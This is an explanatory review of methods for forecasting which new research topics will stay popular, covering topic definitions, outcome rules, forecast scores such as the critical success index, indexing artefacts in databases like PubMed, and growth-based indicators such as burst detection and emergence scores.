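# Forecasting which new research topics will sustain their popularity: methods, indicators and evidence

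## What is being forecast and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting the popularity of research topics is a problem in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. Studies define a topic in different ways, for example by a keyword or by a group of papers that cite one another. A topic's popularity is the number of papers on it in a year, or its share of all papers that year. The forecaster chooses a forecast date, uses only information that existed on that date, and predicts which topics will attract many papers over a stated horizon, often a few years. It is harder to predict which of them will keep attracting papers after that.

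Funding bodies want forecasts so they can support promising subjects early. Wang (2017), in *A Bibliometric Model for Identifying Emerging Research Topics*, mentions a project that the European Research Council supported in 2009, partly to find emerging areas and partly to learn how far its own grants had contributed to them. Governments and armed forces worry that a rival's science will surprise them. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, list American programmes that address this concern, going back to the 1960s. The latest was run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm from 2011 to 2017. Forecasts also matter to researchers choosing a subject.

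Sustained popularity is hard to forecast because most new topics stay small. Lu, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics*, followed 1,279 new concepts that entered Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the controlled vocabulary of the biomedical database PubMed, between 2001 and 2010. By the end of 2019, 795 of them (62%) had never reached 25 papers in a year. Another 315 (25%) had reached that level and held it, 101 (8%) had reached it and then dropped below it for two years running, and 68 (5%) had dropped and recovered. The median concept had collected 113 papers in all and the most popular nearly 11,000, while 26 concepts had none. Even these concepts had better prospects than most new topics, since an editor had already judged each of them worth a heading.

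### From research fronts to emerging topics

Attempts to detect new subjects from the literature go back to 1965, when the historian of science Derek de Solla Price studied which papers cite which. He found that citations link new papers closely to a small set of recent ones and only loosely to everything older, and he called this active edge of the literature the research front. One of his examples was the literature on N-rays, about 200 papers on a form of radiation that physicists believed they had discovered in the early 1900s but that does not exist. The earliest of those papers cite one another densely, which Price thought typical of a new field. Dense citation among early papers therefore does not guarantee that a field will last.

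*Co‐citation in the scientific literature* (Small, 1973) gave a way to draw such fronts. The co-citation frequency of two documents is the number of later papers that cite both. Linking documents that are often cited together produces clusters that correspond to scientific specialties, and Small drew one such network for particle physics. According to Clarivate, the company behind the Web of Science citation index, Price called the work "revolutionary in its implications" and imagined a giant atlas of scientific papers, kept current in real time. Such an atlas would lag behind research, because two papers have no co-citation link until someone writes and publishes a third that cites both.

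For the next forty years, bibliometricians developed more methods without agreeing on what they were looking for. Lu and colleagues, following an earlier review, date the next stage from *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015), which collected the definitions in 12 core studies and drew five attributes from them.

Radical novelty means that a technology works on a different basic principle from earlier technologies with the same purpose, or that an old technology enters a field where it is new. Wireless, for example, began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves and became novel again with telegraphy, broadcasting and Wi-Fi. Relatively fast growth means growth faster than that of other technologies in the same domain, whether in papers, people, money or products. Coherence means that a community with shared terms has formed, separated from its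 parent fields and stayed together for some time. Prominent impact means a considerable effect on the economy and society, or at least on one domain, such as the treatment of a single disease. Uncertainty and ambiguity arise because most of this impact lies in the future, so nobody can yet put dependable probabilities on the outcomes, and different groups attach different meanings to the technology.

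Of the 12 studies, nine mention impact, seven mention uncertainty, three mention growth and two mention novelty. Yet bibliometric researchers measure growth more often than any other attribute, presumably because it is easy to count with a database.

Rotolo and colleagues ask what an analyst could observe of each attribute while a technology is still new, rather than in hindsight. Coherence is the easiest to observe early, because an analyst can count competing names dwindling to one, an acronym taking hold, and conference sessions and then specialist journals appearing. Judging novelty mostly requires reading reviews and editorials, because the networks of words and citations that reveal it need years of data, although networks built from a paper's own words or reference list work sooner than those that wait for later citations. Growth does not show in papers or patents at the very beginning,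 so Rotolo and colleagues suggest using funding data and download counts instead, both of which were largely untried when they wrote. Early impact exists only as expectation, which promoters have reason to inflate. Press releases before the launch of the Segway scooter, for example, claimed that it would change walking. Rotolo and colleagues know of almost no usable count for uncertainty.

The attributes also change in opposite directions. In Rotolo and colleagues' stylised account, novelty is highest before growth starts and declines as the technology takes off. A forecaster who waits for a convincing growth curve will therefore identify a topic after it has lost some of its novelty.

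Wang adapts this definition from technologies to research topics. The adapted definition replaces social and economic impact with scientific impact, because scientific impact appears fairly soon after a topic emerges, and it drops uncertainty. The remaining criteria are easier to compute, but a topic must accumulate papers and citations before it qualifies, so the method identifies topics that are already emerging.

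### Three tasks under one name

Work on "emerging topics" mixes three tasks. Detection means identifying topics that are already rising. Forecasting a rise means identifying topics before they grow. Forecasting sustained popularity means predicting which popular topics will stay at or above a stated level for a stated time.

Much of the literature attempts none of these forecasts. Wang cites a 2010 complaint that most quantitative studies start from technologies that experts have already picked out and then describe them in numbers. Klavans and colleagues found more than 25,000 documents in the Scopus database with "emerging technology" in the abstract, and judged that the vast majority declare a technology to be emerging and then describe it. In their own work, they do try to forecast a rise, by predicting which of roughly 100,000 research communities (clusters of papers that cite one another)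 will grow exceptionally over the next three years. A community that did so would count as a success even if it collapsed in the fourth year. An old subject in revival can also qualify.

The three tasks differ in difficulty, and the base rate, the share of all candidates that succeed, gives a first idea of how much. In the biomedical data of Lu and colleagues, 484 of 1,279 concepts reached 25 papers in some year, so the base rate for rising at all is 38%. Of those 484, 315 (65%) kept their popularity. The base rate for both rising and staying popular, judged from the start, is 25%. Picking at random among the concepts that had already risen would be right about two times in three, so 60% precision on that task is worse than chance. The same precision in forecasting which concepts on the whole list will rise and stay popular would be impressive. Calculating a base rate requires a record of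 the topics that failed, which Rotolo and colleagues noted that studies often lack.

### Precision, recall and the critical success index

Scoring begins with an outcome rule, which sets numerical criteria for whether a topic succeeded. Each candidate topic then falls into one of four groups: correct flags, false flags, missed successes, and topics correctly left unflagged.

Take an invented case. Of 1,000 new topics, 20 succeed, so the base rate is 2%. A method flags 30 topics and 10 of the flags are right. Precision, the share of flagged topics that succeed, is 10/30, or 33%. Recall, the share of successful topics that the method flagged, is 10/20, or 50%. The critical success index (CSI) puts both kinds of error into one number:

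CSI = correct flags / (correct flags + false flags + missed successes)

With 10 correct flags, 20 false flags and 10 missed successes, the score is 10/40, or 25%. The table compares the method with three ways of forecasting that require no knowledge of any topic.

| Strategy | Topics flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | CSI | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method | 30 | 10 | 33% | 50% | 25% | 97% |
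| Flag 30 at random (on average) | 30 | 0.6 | 2% | 3% | about 1% | 95% |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The last column shows why it is not enough to count correct verdicts. A forecaster who flags nothing is right 980 times out of 1,000, and the method only 970 times. The same problem arose in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published 2,803 tornado predictions and reported that more than 96% were correct (Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*). Critics quickly replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98%. But Finley did have skill, because 28 of his 100 tornado predictions were right, and chance would have given him about two. The CSI, which dates from the same year and the same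 dispute, reflects that skill. Finley scores 23% (28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses), and a forecaster who always says "no tornado" scores zero.

Topic forecasters borrowed both the index and a standard of success from meteorology. According to Klavans and colleagues, state-of-the-art forecasts of a major storm three days ahead are right one time in three and miss about half of the storms that occur. These rates match the 33% and 50% in the invented example, so they give the same index of 25%, which the American intelligence programme adopted as its target.

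The CSI can be calculated from precision and recall alone, since 1/CSI = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1. In the example, 1/CSI is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the CSI is 25%. A forecaster who flags every topic has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate, so the CSI also equals the base rate. Flagging every topic therefore gives a CSI of 2% when 20 of 1,000 topics succeed, and 25% when 250 succeed, which meets the storm forecasters' standard without any skill.

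A CSI therefore means little without the base rate. If a second method flags 375 topics on the list with 250 successes and gets 125 right, its precision is 33%, its recall 50% and its CSI 25%, the same as the first method's. But 375 random flags on that list would have hit about 94 successes, so the second method found a third more than expected by chance, while the first found nearly seventeen times as many as expected by chance.

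Published scores differ in this way. Lu and colleagues count the most popular quarter of each year's new concepts as successes, so flagging every concept would give a CSI of about 25%. Their model scores 27%, barely better, when it predicts in the first year after a concept enters the vocabulary, and about 40% at its best, in the sixth year. Successes are much rarer in the study by Klavans and colleagues. Of the 27,302 communities that had at least 20 papers in 2013, 1,177 (4.3%) went on to exceptional growth. A CSI of 25% on that list is about six times what flagging every community would give. Lu and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores, but their reason is that their own candidates are all new topics and those of Klavans and colleagues are not.

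Meteorologists have corrections for this. *Definitions of Threat Score, Equitable Threat Score and Bias Score*, a guide from the US weather agency NOAA, calls the CSI the "threat score" and cautions that rarer events get poorer scores. The "equitable" version subtracts the number of hits expected by chance from both the top and the bottom of the fraction. It gives 24% and 8% on the two invented lists, and a forecast that flags everything always scores zero.

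Ebert and Milne go further and would drop the CSI for rare events, because the same value can be better than chance on one occasion and worse on another. Of the scores in the literature they accept only the Peirce skill score, which is recall minus the share of failures that the forecaster wrongly flagged. For the first invented method it is 50% − 2% = 48%. Their argument about chance is sound, but they write about avalanches and tornadoes, where a missed event is usually far worse than a false alarm, and the Peirce score penalises false alarms only lightly when events are rare. A cruder method that flagged 100 of the 1,000 topics and got 15 right would raise the Peirce score to 66% and lower the CSI to 14%, but a funder with money for thirty projects would be unlikely to consider it an improvement.

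Any score that uses correct rejections, the topics a forecast was right not to pick, also has a practical problem, because their number depends on how finely a study divides science into topics. If a study split every unpopular topic in two, the number of correct rejections would nearly double, though the forecasts would be no better. This would not affect the CSI, but it would change the base rate that a reader needs to interpret it.

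The choice of score also affects what a flag means. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts based on fixed risk measures* (2021) gives the rule for maximising expected CSI, which is to flag a case when its probability of success exceeds hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), counted over the forecasts so far. This threshold is 10/50, or 20%, for the invented method and lower for a less skilful forecaster, so a method may well flag a topic that its own author expects to fail.

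## How a topic is defined and its popularity measured

A study can define topics by thesaurus headings, keywords in papers, clusters of papers linked by citations, or statistical models that group words. The choice affects how finely the study divides science, how soon a new topic becomes visible, and sometimes whether it does so at all.

### Ways to delimit a topic

A thesaurus such as MeSH gives each concept one heading, so papers on "heart attacks" and on "myocardial infarction" count towards the same topic. Lu and colleagues chose MeSH because the wording of free text varies too much for them to track one concept over many years.

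The drawback of MeSH headings is delay, because an editor has to notice a concept and approve a heading. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) compares the dates of MeSH headings with a program's estimates of when the literature on each topic began to rise. The heading came one year after the estimated start for long COVID, just over four years after it for federated learning, graph neural networks and the drug tirzepatide, and seven years after it for spatial transcriptomics, a way of mapping gene activity within a tissue. For a sixth topic, the heading came first. Gracia picked these topics and calculated the dates in 2026, when the topics' growth was already known, so the six cases show that long delays happen but not how common they are.

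A new heading does not always reflect new research. Editors added 6,195 headings between 2001 and 2010, and Lu and colleagues kept only 1,279 of them. They removed place names, publication types, headings that the library later deleted, headings that replaced an earlier one for the same concept, and headings whose first indexed paper was more than five years older than the heading. Editors add some headings only to reorganize the hierarchy. In 2002, for example, they added "Primate T-lymphotropic virus 2" to group the human and simian forms of a virus.

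Keywords need no editor, so a keyword can appear with a topic's first paper. But early papers may not use the name that later sticks. Gracia found that in July 2011 PubMed held eight records on the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir. All eight used its code name, PSI-7977, so a search for "sofosbuvir" would have missed them. Established names change too. After microbiologists renamed *Clostridium difficile* as *Clostridioides difficile*, a simple keyword count would show one topic declining and a new one appearing.

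Merging variant keywords helps, but the results depend on which ones are merged. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five conferences and grouped variant spellings under common labels. In 2025, 1,296 papers carried the label "large language models", while 3,720 had some keyword containing "language model". Growth rates also depend on the grouping. Four labels that stayed separate grew at very different rates in one year: "agent" grew 4.3-fold, "agents" 8.3-fold, "llm agents" 11-fold and "multi-agent system" 4.7-fold. All four describe much the same research, so a forecaster who scored them separately could record four successes for one topic.

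Citation clusters, such as the research communities of Klavans and colleagues, group papers by citation links instead of names, so papers on one problem stay together whatever their authors call it. But a topic needs links before it can form a cluster. Klavans and colleagues built their model on papers up to 2012 and assigned each later paper to an existing community, so no new community could form after 2012. Few small communities in the model show growth in the years around 2012. Klavans and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may be unable to pick out communities with only a year or two of history, or that the larger communities may have absorbed the papers added later.

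A breakthrough can also first appear as growth in an old cluster. When physicists found a scalable way to make graphene in 2004, communities already studying graphite could start working on it immediately. New communities formed only later, around applications such as batteries.

Rebuilding the clusters some years later does recover young communities, but it relies on hindsight. Klavans and colleagues built a model on data up to 2018, which placed papers from 2010 using 69 million references and 39 million later citations. They estimate that fewer than 1% of papers a year would change community as citations accumulate, which they do not consider severe. But that figure is an average over all of science. Papers on a new topic have few links to hold them in place, so the share may be higher for new topics, which matter most here.

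Statistical topic models sort the words in a set of papers into groups that tend to occur together, and link each paper to the groups it matches. *Evaluation of unsupervised static topic models' emergence detection ability* (Li, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) compared two such models with co-word clustering, which groups words by how often they share a paper. The older model, LDA, treats each paper as a mixture of topics and ignores word order. The newer one, BERTopic, uses a neural network to place texts of similar meaning close together, then groups texts in dense regions into topics.

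The three methods gave different dates for the growth of research on bias and fairness in language processing. LDA showed a rise between 1995 and 2005, and co-word clustering showed a gradual increase from the early 2000s. BERTopic gave weak signals before 2000 but showed no lasting growth until after 2010. Li and colleagues conclude that co-word clustering detects new topics earliest, though they base this on a few cases they inspected by eye.

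Their numerical test covers only LDA and BERTopic. They trained each model once on a few years of papers and once on the whole collection, then compared which papers the two versions placed in growing topics. Agreement, measured by the F1 score (an average of precision and recall), was about 80% for LDA and 57% for BERTopic. LDA was therefore more stable, but the test doesn't show whether its classifications were correct, because there was no outside standard to compare them with.

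Both models are also poor at finding small topics in this set-up. Li and colleagues fixed the number of topics at 100 and dropped every word that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the documents. Their collection had 171,499 biomedical papers, so a new term was excluded until it had appeared in about 17 of them. Even then, it would join one of 100 topics averaging about 1,700 papers each.

### Four outcome rules

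After defining its topics, a study needs a rule for deciding which ones succeeded. In the formulas below, n(y) is the number of papers on a topic in year y, s(y) is the topic's share of all papers that year, and F is the forecast year.

- Rule (a), growing share, from Klavans and colleagues: [s(F+3) / s(P)]^(1/(F+3−P)) > 1.08, where P is the year, up to and including F, in which the share was highest.
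- Rule (b), tripling, from Gracia: n(F+3) ≥ 3 × n(F−1) and n(F+3) ≥ 100. The topic has shrunk if n(F+3) ≤ 0.7 × n(F−1).
- Rule (c), tripled peak, from Khanbayov and Kurban: the largest of n(F+1), n(F+2) and n(F+3) ≥ 3 × n(F).
- Rule (d), 25 papers, from Lu and colleagues: the topic emerges if n(y) ≥ 25 in any year. It is "not sustained" if it later stays below 25 for two years in a row, and "fluctuated" if it then returns to 25.

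The 8% in rule (a) comes from business, where consultants have long treated 10% annual growth as the mark of a promising market. Total scientific output grows by about 2% a year, so the number of papers on a topic grows by about 10% a year if the topic's share of that output grows by 8%.

Klavans and colleagues measure a community's growth from its earlier peak so that they don't count a recovery as new growth. One community in their data grew by 14.8% a year from 2014 to 2017, but it had shrunk after a peak in 2012, and measured from that peak it grew by only 6.3%. Their main analysis also leaves out communities with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year, because a community of five papers would need only two more to meet the growth threshold.

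The other thresholds are looser conventions. Gracia fixes each forecast on 30 June, so F−1 is the last complete year the forecaster can see. Khanbayov and Kurban judge only topics with at least 10 papers in the forecast year. Lu and colleagues took their threshold of 25 papers a year from their own data, where three quarters of the headings averaged fewer. They require two low years because one could be chance.

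The rules require very different amounts of growth. A topic meets rule (a) if its share rises by 26% in three years. Rules (b) and (c) require a topic to triple, which means growing by about 32% a year for four years under (b) and about 44% a year for three years under (c).

Rules (a) and (c) differ less than they seem to, because rule (c) counts papers, not shares. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that merely kept its share would have had 2.3 times as many papers, and one whose share rose by a third would have had three times as many. Rule (c) therefore depends on the growth rate of the field, although Khanbayov and Kurban write that its relative threshold removes this dependence.

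### One topic under all four rules

Suppose a new topic has 5, 12, 30, 40, 45, 38, 22 and 20 papers in years 1 to 8, and the forecast year is year 3.

Under rule (a), the highest count so far is 30, in year 3 itself, and the target year is year 6, with 38 papers. Annual growth is (38/30)^(1/3) = 1.082, or 8.2%. If total output is flat, the topic's share grows at the same rate and the topic succeeds. If total output grows by 2% a year, the share grows by a factor of 1.082/1.02 = 1.061, or 6.1% a year, and the topic fails.

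Under rule (b), the topic has neither succeeded nor shrunk, because it more than tripled, from 12 papers in year 2 to 38 in year 6, but is still below 100. Under rule (c), the topic fails because its later peak of 45 papers is only 1.5 times the 30 papers of the forecast year. Under rule (d), the topic has emerged and is still popular in year 6.

The table repeats the exercise for neighbouring forecast years. The column for rule (d) gives the topic's status three years after the forecast.

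| Forecast year | Papers | (a), total output flat | (a), total output +2% a year | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | Success (55%), but under 20 papers | Success (52%), but under 20 papers | Neither (9-fold, under 100 papers) | Success (3.75-fold) | Popular |
| 3 | 30 | Success (8.2%) | Failure (6.1%) | Neither (3.2-fold, under 100 papers) | Failure (1.5-fold) | Popular |
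| 4 | 40 | Failure | Failure | Neither (0.73-fold) | Failure (1.1-fold) | Popular |
| 5 | 45 | Failure | Failure | Shrunk (0.5-fold) | Failure (0.8-fold) | Not sustained |

Moving the forecast by one year turns a success under rule (c) into a failure. Under rule (d), the result depends on when the data end. After year 7 the topic has had only one year below 25 papers, so a study that stopped there would class it as sustained, but one more year of data would change that to "not sustained". This affects real results. Lu and colleagues stopped counting at the end of 2019, so a heading from 2001 had 19 years to rise or fade, while one from 2010 had only ten.

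Some rules depend on a topic's size as well as the shape of its trend. If every number in the series were ten times larger, the results under rules (a) and (c) would not change, apart from the effect of the minimum sizes. But in year 3 the topic would succeed under rule (b), with 380 papers against 120, and under rule (d) it would remain popular to the end, since 200 papers is far above 25. A study that merges related keywords into one large topic will therefore record more successes under rules (b) and (d) than one that keeps them separate, even if both follow the same papers.

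Only rule (d) tests whether popularity lasts. A topic can satisfy rule (c) by tripling in the first year and collapsing in the second. Rules (a) and (b) depend only on the third year.

### How rare success is

Gracia reports that, of the topics the program tracks across all of PubMed, 1.4% succeeded under rule (b) and 9.4% shrank. The median topic grew 1.18-fold, and 99% grew less than 3.45-fold. About 1.7% tripled, so most topics that tripled also reached 100 papers, which suggests that the tracked list already leaves out most very small topics. Gracia has a financial interest in the company that holds the program's specification and sells the lists the program produces. The specification is unpublished, so outsiders can apply the rule to their own counts but cannot reproduce Gracia's.

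The share of topics that shrank rose from 3.6% among forecasts dated 2017 to 15.8% among those dated 2022, while the share of successes halved. Gracia points to the COVID-19 literature, which dominates the later years. Rule (b) compares raw counts, so a topic that grew sharply during the pandemic started from a high base and could easily lose 30%.

The other rules give higher base rates. The rate was 4.3% under rule (a), 13.5% (30 of 223 topics) under rule (c) in a field that was more than doubling, and 38% for "emerging" under rule (d).

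Small changes to a single rule also change the success rate. Gracia calculated how many of 120 random picks from a shortlist of promising topics would succeed under different versions of rule (b). Under the original rule, an average of 26.7 would succeed. Requiring topics to double instead of triple raised this to 32.5, and raising the minimum from 100 papers to 200 cut it to 11.3. Measuring growth from two years before the forecast instead of one reduced the number of shrinking topics from 15.1 to 6.1.

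### False rises and false falls

The staff who run bibliographic databases keep changing them, and some of the changes look just like the birth or death of a topic.

Measures of a topic's popularity can be wrong when old papers acquire new terms. According to the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE Data Changes—2022* (2021), the library typically leaves older papers as they are when it creates a heading for a new concept. The count of papers under that heading then starts near zero, however old the subject is. But the library does update existing records when it renames a heading, or when a new heading replaces a combination of old ones. In the update for 2022, for example, "Shoulder Injuries" replaced "Shoulder Joint/injuries". Gracia found a heading created in 2019 on articles from 2006, and on 931 records that the library had finished processing before 2018. A researcher who dated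 the topic from its oldest record would place its start years too early. A test that used those records would also suffer from information leakage, since nobody could have searched for the heading at the time.

New labels for old work cause the opposite error, in which an old topic seems to appear suddenly. One heading Gracia measured already had 1,411 records on the day it was created. A new heading can also make an older one seem to decline. Indexers must use the most specific heading available, so when a broad heading gains a narrower one, they assign later papers on the narrower subject to the new heading, and the broad heading's count drops even though the research continues.

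Ambiguous acronyms can attach unrelated older papers to a topic. PubTator, a service that tags papers with the concepts they mention, tags "SOF" as sofosbuvir. In reproductive biology, SOF has meant synthetic oviductal fluid, a medium for growing embryos, since the 1970s. At the date Gracia's program gave for the drug's rise, 26 of the 34 records tagged as sofosbuvir were about something else. Gracia confirmed 52 such confusions, covering about 2.4 million tags, and estimates that about 800 more remain. The false records raise the starting count, which makes a real rise look smaller, and they can make a new topic look too old to qualify as emerging. The simplest check is to read the oldest records, because a drug first described in 2010 cannot have papers from decades before.

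Late indexing makes topics appear to decline in the most recent years. When Klavans and colleagues updated their data in January 2016, Scopus supplied 1.69 million papers published in 2015. By May 2018 the total for that year was 2.45 million, so the first count had included only 69% of them. Totals for older years also keep growing, and the total for 2012 rose by 11% after the original count. Dividing a topic's count by all papers from the same year removes much of this error, but not all of it if some fields are indexed later than others. PubMed adds papers faster. Three months after the end of June 2025, it held 97.9% of the papers from that month that it held a year later.

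A paper can appear in PubMed before it is assigned subject headings. Sticco (2024), in *MEDLINE Indexing Update*, reports a lag of one to three months and a backlog of about 850,000 records before the National Library of Medicine automated indexing in 2022. Counts of headings made at the time would have missed some recent papers, but the lag is now one day.

Automation removed the indexing delay but put two breaks in any series of MeSH counts that runs from 2015 to 2025. Software had suggested headings to human indexers since 2002. The National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021) set out a plan for an algorithm called MTIA to index every paper by mid-2022, with people checking selected subjects such as genes. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, a 2026 review, attributes this change to backlogs, shrinking resources and the growing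 number of new records, which reached 1.4 million in 2022. The second break came in April 2024, when a machine-learning model called MTIX replaced MTIA.

Known indexing errors could lower or raise a topic's count without any change in the research. The title of *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (2025) describes an error that would lower it. *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* (2025) examines errors of precision, in which papers receive headings that do not fit, and these would raise it. The best indication of scale concerns a standard filter that literature searchers use to remove animal studies. *Still a filtering failure?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the filter wrongly removed studies of people nearly seven times as often when MTIA had indexed them as when a person had. This finding concerns the headings for humans and animals,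 and the effect on a typical research topic could be much smaller or larger. Gracia noticed the switch in PubMed but did not measure its size.

Since 2018 each completed record has included its indexing method, so a researcher can count human and automated indexing separately. This is most useful for the years up to 2022, because there is little human indexing after that to compare.

The break affects some of the four outcome rules more than others. A forecast made in 2021 under rule (b) using MeSH headings would compare papers from 2020, indexed partly by people, with papers from 2024, indexed by two different algorithms. A change of indexer alone would seldom triple a count, though it might push a slowly declining topic past the 30% threshold. Rule (d) is more sensitive, because a topic with 26 papers a year would count as no longer popular if it lost only two of them two years running.

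## Growth in publications as a predictor

The simplest way to forecast a topic's popularity is to measure how fast it has been growing and assume the growth will continue. This needs only yearly publication counts, so a forecaster can do it for every topic in a database. But many topics grow for a year or two by chance, or because of a single event, and then fall back. The methods differ mainly in how forecasters try to tell a lasting rise from a temporary one.

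### Growth ratios

A growth ratio is the number of recent papers on a topic divided by the number of earlier ones. A topic that goes from 2 papers to 6 has a ratio of 3, and so does one that goes from 200 to 600. The ratio doesn't reflect how widely the work is spread, since one laboratory could produce four extra papers but 400 would take many laboratories.

The yearly number of papers on a small topic often triples by chance. If a topic averages 4 papers a year with no trend, and the papers appear independently, the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution. The probability that the count at least triples from one year to the next is then about 9%, excluding rises from zero. For a topic that averages 40 papers a year, it is below one in 10,000. Among 10,000 topics that average 4 papers a year, about 900 would at least triple by chance each year, and a forecaster who picked the twenty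 topics with the highest growth ratios might pick only these.

The table compares the ratio with the number of extra papers, the ratio after adding 10 to both counts, and the standardised difference. The standardised difference is the number of extra papers divided by the square root of the two counts' sum. It measures how many standard deviations the change is from zero if the topic's true rate has not changed.

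| Earlier papers | Recent papers | Ratio | Extra papers | Ratio after adding 10 | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 60 | 3.0 | 40 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 600 | 3.0 | 400 | 2.9 | 14.1 |
| 2,000 | 2,200 | 1.1 | 200 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

Counting extra papers favours large topics, the opposite bias to the ratio, because a 10% rise in a huge topic adds more papers than a tripling in a topic of 20. Adding 10 to both counts before taking the ratio gives sensible results in all four cases, but the number 10 is arbitrary, and a larger one would delay the detection of genuinely new topics. The standardised difference guards best against chance fluctuations, though it still favours large topics. Many studies set a minimum number of papers, such as the 20 that Klavans and colleagues require, and so miss smaller topics.

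None of these measures uses more than two counts. A topic with 20, 20, 20 and 60 papers in successive years gets the same ratio as one with 20, 33, 46 and 60, although the first may be a one-year spike.

### Burst detection

Burst detection uses the whole series of publication counts. Kleinberg (2002) developed it in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* to organise a large archive of personal email, in which messages on one subject tend to arrive in bursts. The method assumes that a topic is always in one of several hidden states, each with its own expected rate of papers, and infers the state from the counts.

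Kleinberg's version for papers, which arrive in batches, works as follows when there are two states.

1. Set the two rates. In the low state, the topic's expected share of all papers is its average over the whole series, p₀ = R/D, where R is the number of papers on the topic and D the number of all papers. In the high state the expected share is p₁ = s × p₀, and s is often 2.
2. Calculate how badly each year's count fits each state. If r of the year's d papers are on the topic, the cost of a state with share p is −ln[C(d, r) × pʳ × (1 − p)ᵈ⁻ʳ], where C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r papers from d. The expression in brackets is the binomial probability of seeing exactly r papers, so an unlikely count has a high cost.
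3. Charge γ × ln n for every move from the low state to the high one, where n is the number of years and γ is usually 1. Moving down is free.
4. Find the sequence of states with the lowest total cost. A computer can go through the years in order, keeping only the cheapest way to reach each state, so it need not try every sequence.

A burst is a run of years in the high state. Its weight is how much better the high state fits those years than the low state does. The full method has more than two states, each with a rate s times that of the state below, so it can find short, intense bursts within long, mild ones.

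An invented field has 1,000 papers a year, and one of its topics has 48 papers over eight years. The expected count is 6 papers a year in the low state and 12 in the high state. The bottom row of the table shows how much better the high state fits each year's count, before any penalty for moving up.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on the topic | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
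| Saving from the high state | −4.66 | −4.66 | −3.96 | 2.34 | −0.46 | 3.04 | −2.56 | −3.96 |

Moving up to the high state adds a penalty of ln 8, or 2.08. One burst covering years 4 to 6 improves the fit by 4.9, for a net gain of 2.8. Separate bursts in years 4 and 6 would improve it by 5.4 but incur the penalty twice, for a net gain of only 1.2. The best sequence is therefore a single burst that includes year 5, even though that year's 8 papers fit the low state slightly better. The penalty also excludes weak spikes. At these rates, a lone year with 11 papers would improve the fit by only 1.64, which is less than the penalty, so it would not count as a burst.

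A forecaster using this method could have detected the burst immediately, at the end of year 4. The low rate would have been lower then, because the average would have covered only 19 papers in four years. The high state would have fit year 4 better by 3.6, which exceeds the penalty of ln 4, or 1.4, for entering that state. Three years later the topic had 5 papers, fewer than half as many as in year 4. Burst detection can find a rise early, but it doesn't estimate how long the rise will last.

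The example also shows how information leakage can happen. A researcher who runs the method once on a complete series dates the start of each burst using an average that includes later years. A fair test has to recalculate the rates for every forecast date.

Kleinberg applied the method to every word in the paper titles of two database conferences from 1975 to 2001, and listed the 30 heaviest bursts. Seven were still running in 2001, including those for "mining", "web" and "xml". Those that had ended included "deductive" (1985 to 1994), "object-oriented" (1987 to 1994), and "server" and "sql" (both 1996 to 2000). Research on a topic may continue after its burst ends, since a word can return to its average rate and stay there for decades. Some bursts reflected only changes in wording. "Data" and "base" rose in the 1970s because authors wrote "data base" as two words, and in a similar list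 for theoretical computer science, "how" rose in the 1980s because titles beginning "How to" were in fashion.

### The emergence score

A burst requires only a rise in frequency. Carley, Newman and colleagues (2018), in *An indicator of technical emergence*, wanted a measure that also covers novelty, persistence and the formation of a community, which were criteria in the American intelligence programme on emerging topics. Their emergence score ranks terms within one field, such as solar cells. It takes terms from the titles and abstracts of ten years of papers and treats the first three years as a base period and the next seven as an active period. A term has to pass four tests:

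- For persistence, it must appear in at least three years and at least seven papers.
- For novelty, it must appear in fewer than 15% of the papers from the base period.
- For growth, it must appear in at least twice as many papers in the active period as in the base period.
- For community, more than one author must use it, and those authors must not simply be co-authors of the same papers.

The growth test is much weaker than it looks because the active period is 7/3 times as long as the base period. A term with the same number of papers every year has about 2.3 times as many in the active period, so it passes.

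The score for terms that pass is the sum of three trends. The first compares the last three years of the active period with its first three, the second compares the last two years with the two before them, and the third is the slope from year 7 to year 10. A term counts as emergent if it scores at least 1.77, a threshold that Carley and colleagues chose after trying several on different sets of papers. Some of the team worked at Search Technology, the company that wrote the program for the score, so they had an interest in good results.

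Their test used papers on dye-sensitised solar cells, a cheap alternative to silicon cells. They scored terms on three ten-year periods, then measured how fast use of the terms grew in the following three years.

| Scoring period | Emergent terms | Their later growth per year | Later growth per year, all terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2000 | 13 | 97% | 21% |
| 1996–2005 | 77 | 45% | 19% |
| 2001–2010 | 107 | 34% | 20% |

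Emergent terms grew faster each time, but their lead shrank from 76 percentage points to 14. The largest lead comes from 13 terms in a very young field, where a few extra papers produce a large percentage increase. Every emergent term still appeared in the next three years, but a single paper was enough to count. Carley and colleagues also chose a field that they already knew had grown. They ran the score on non-linear programming as well, a mature branch of mathematics, and found 22 to 32 emergent terms in each period, but they did not report whether those terms went on to grow.

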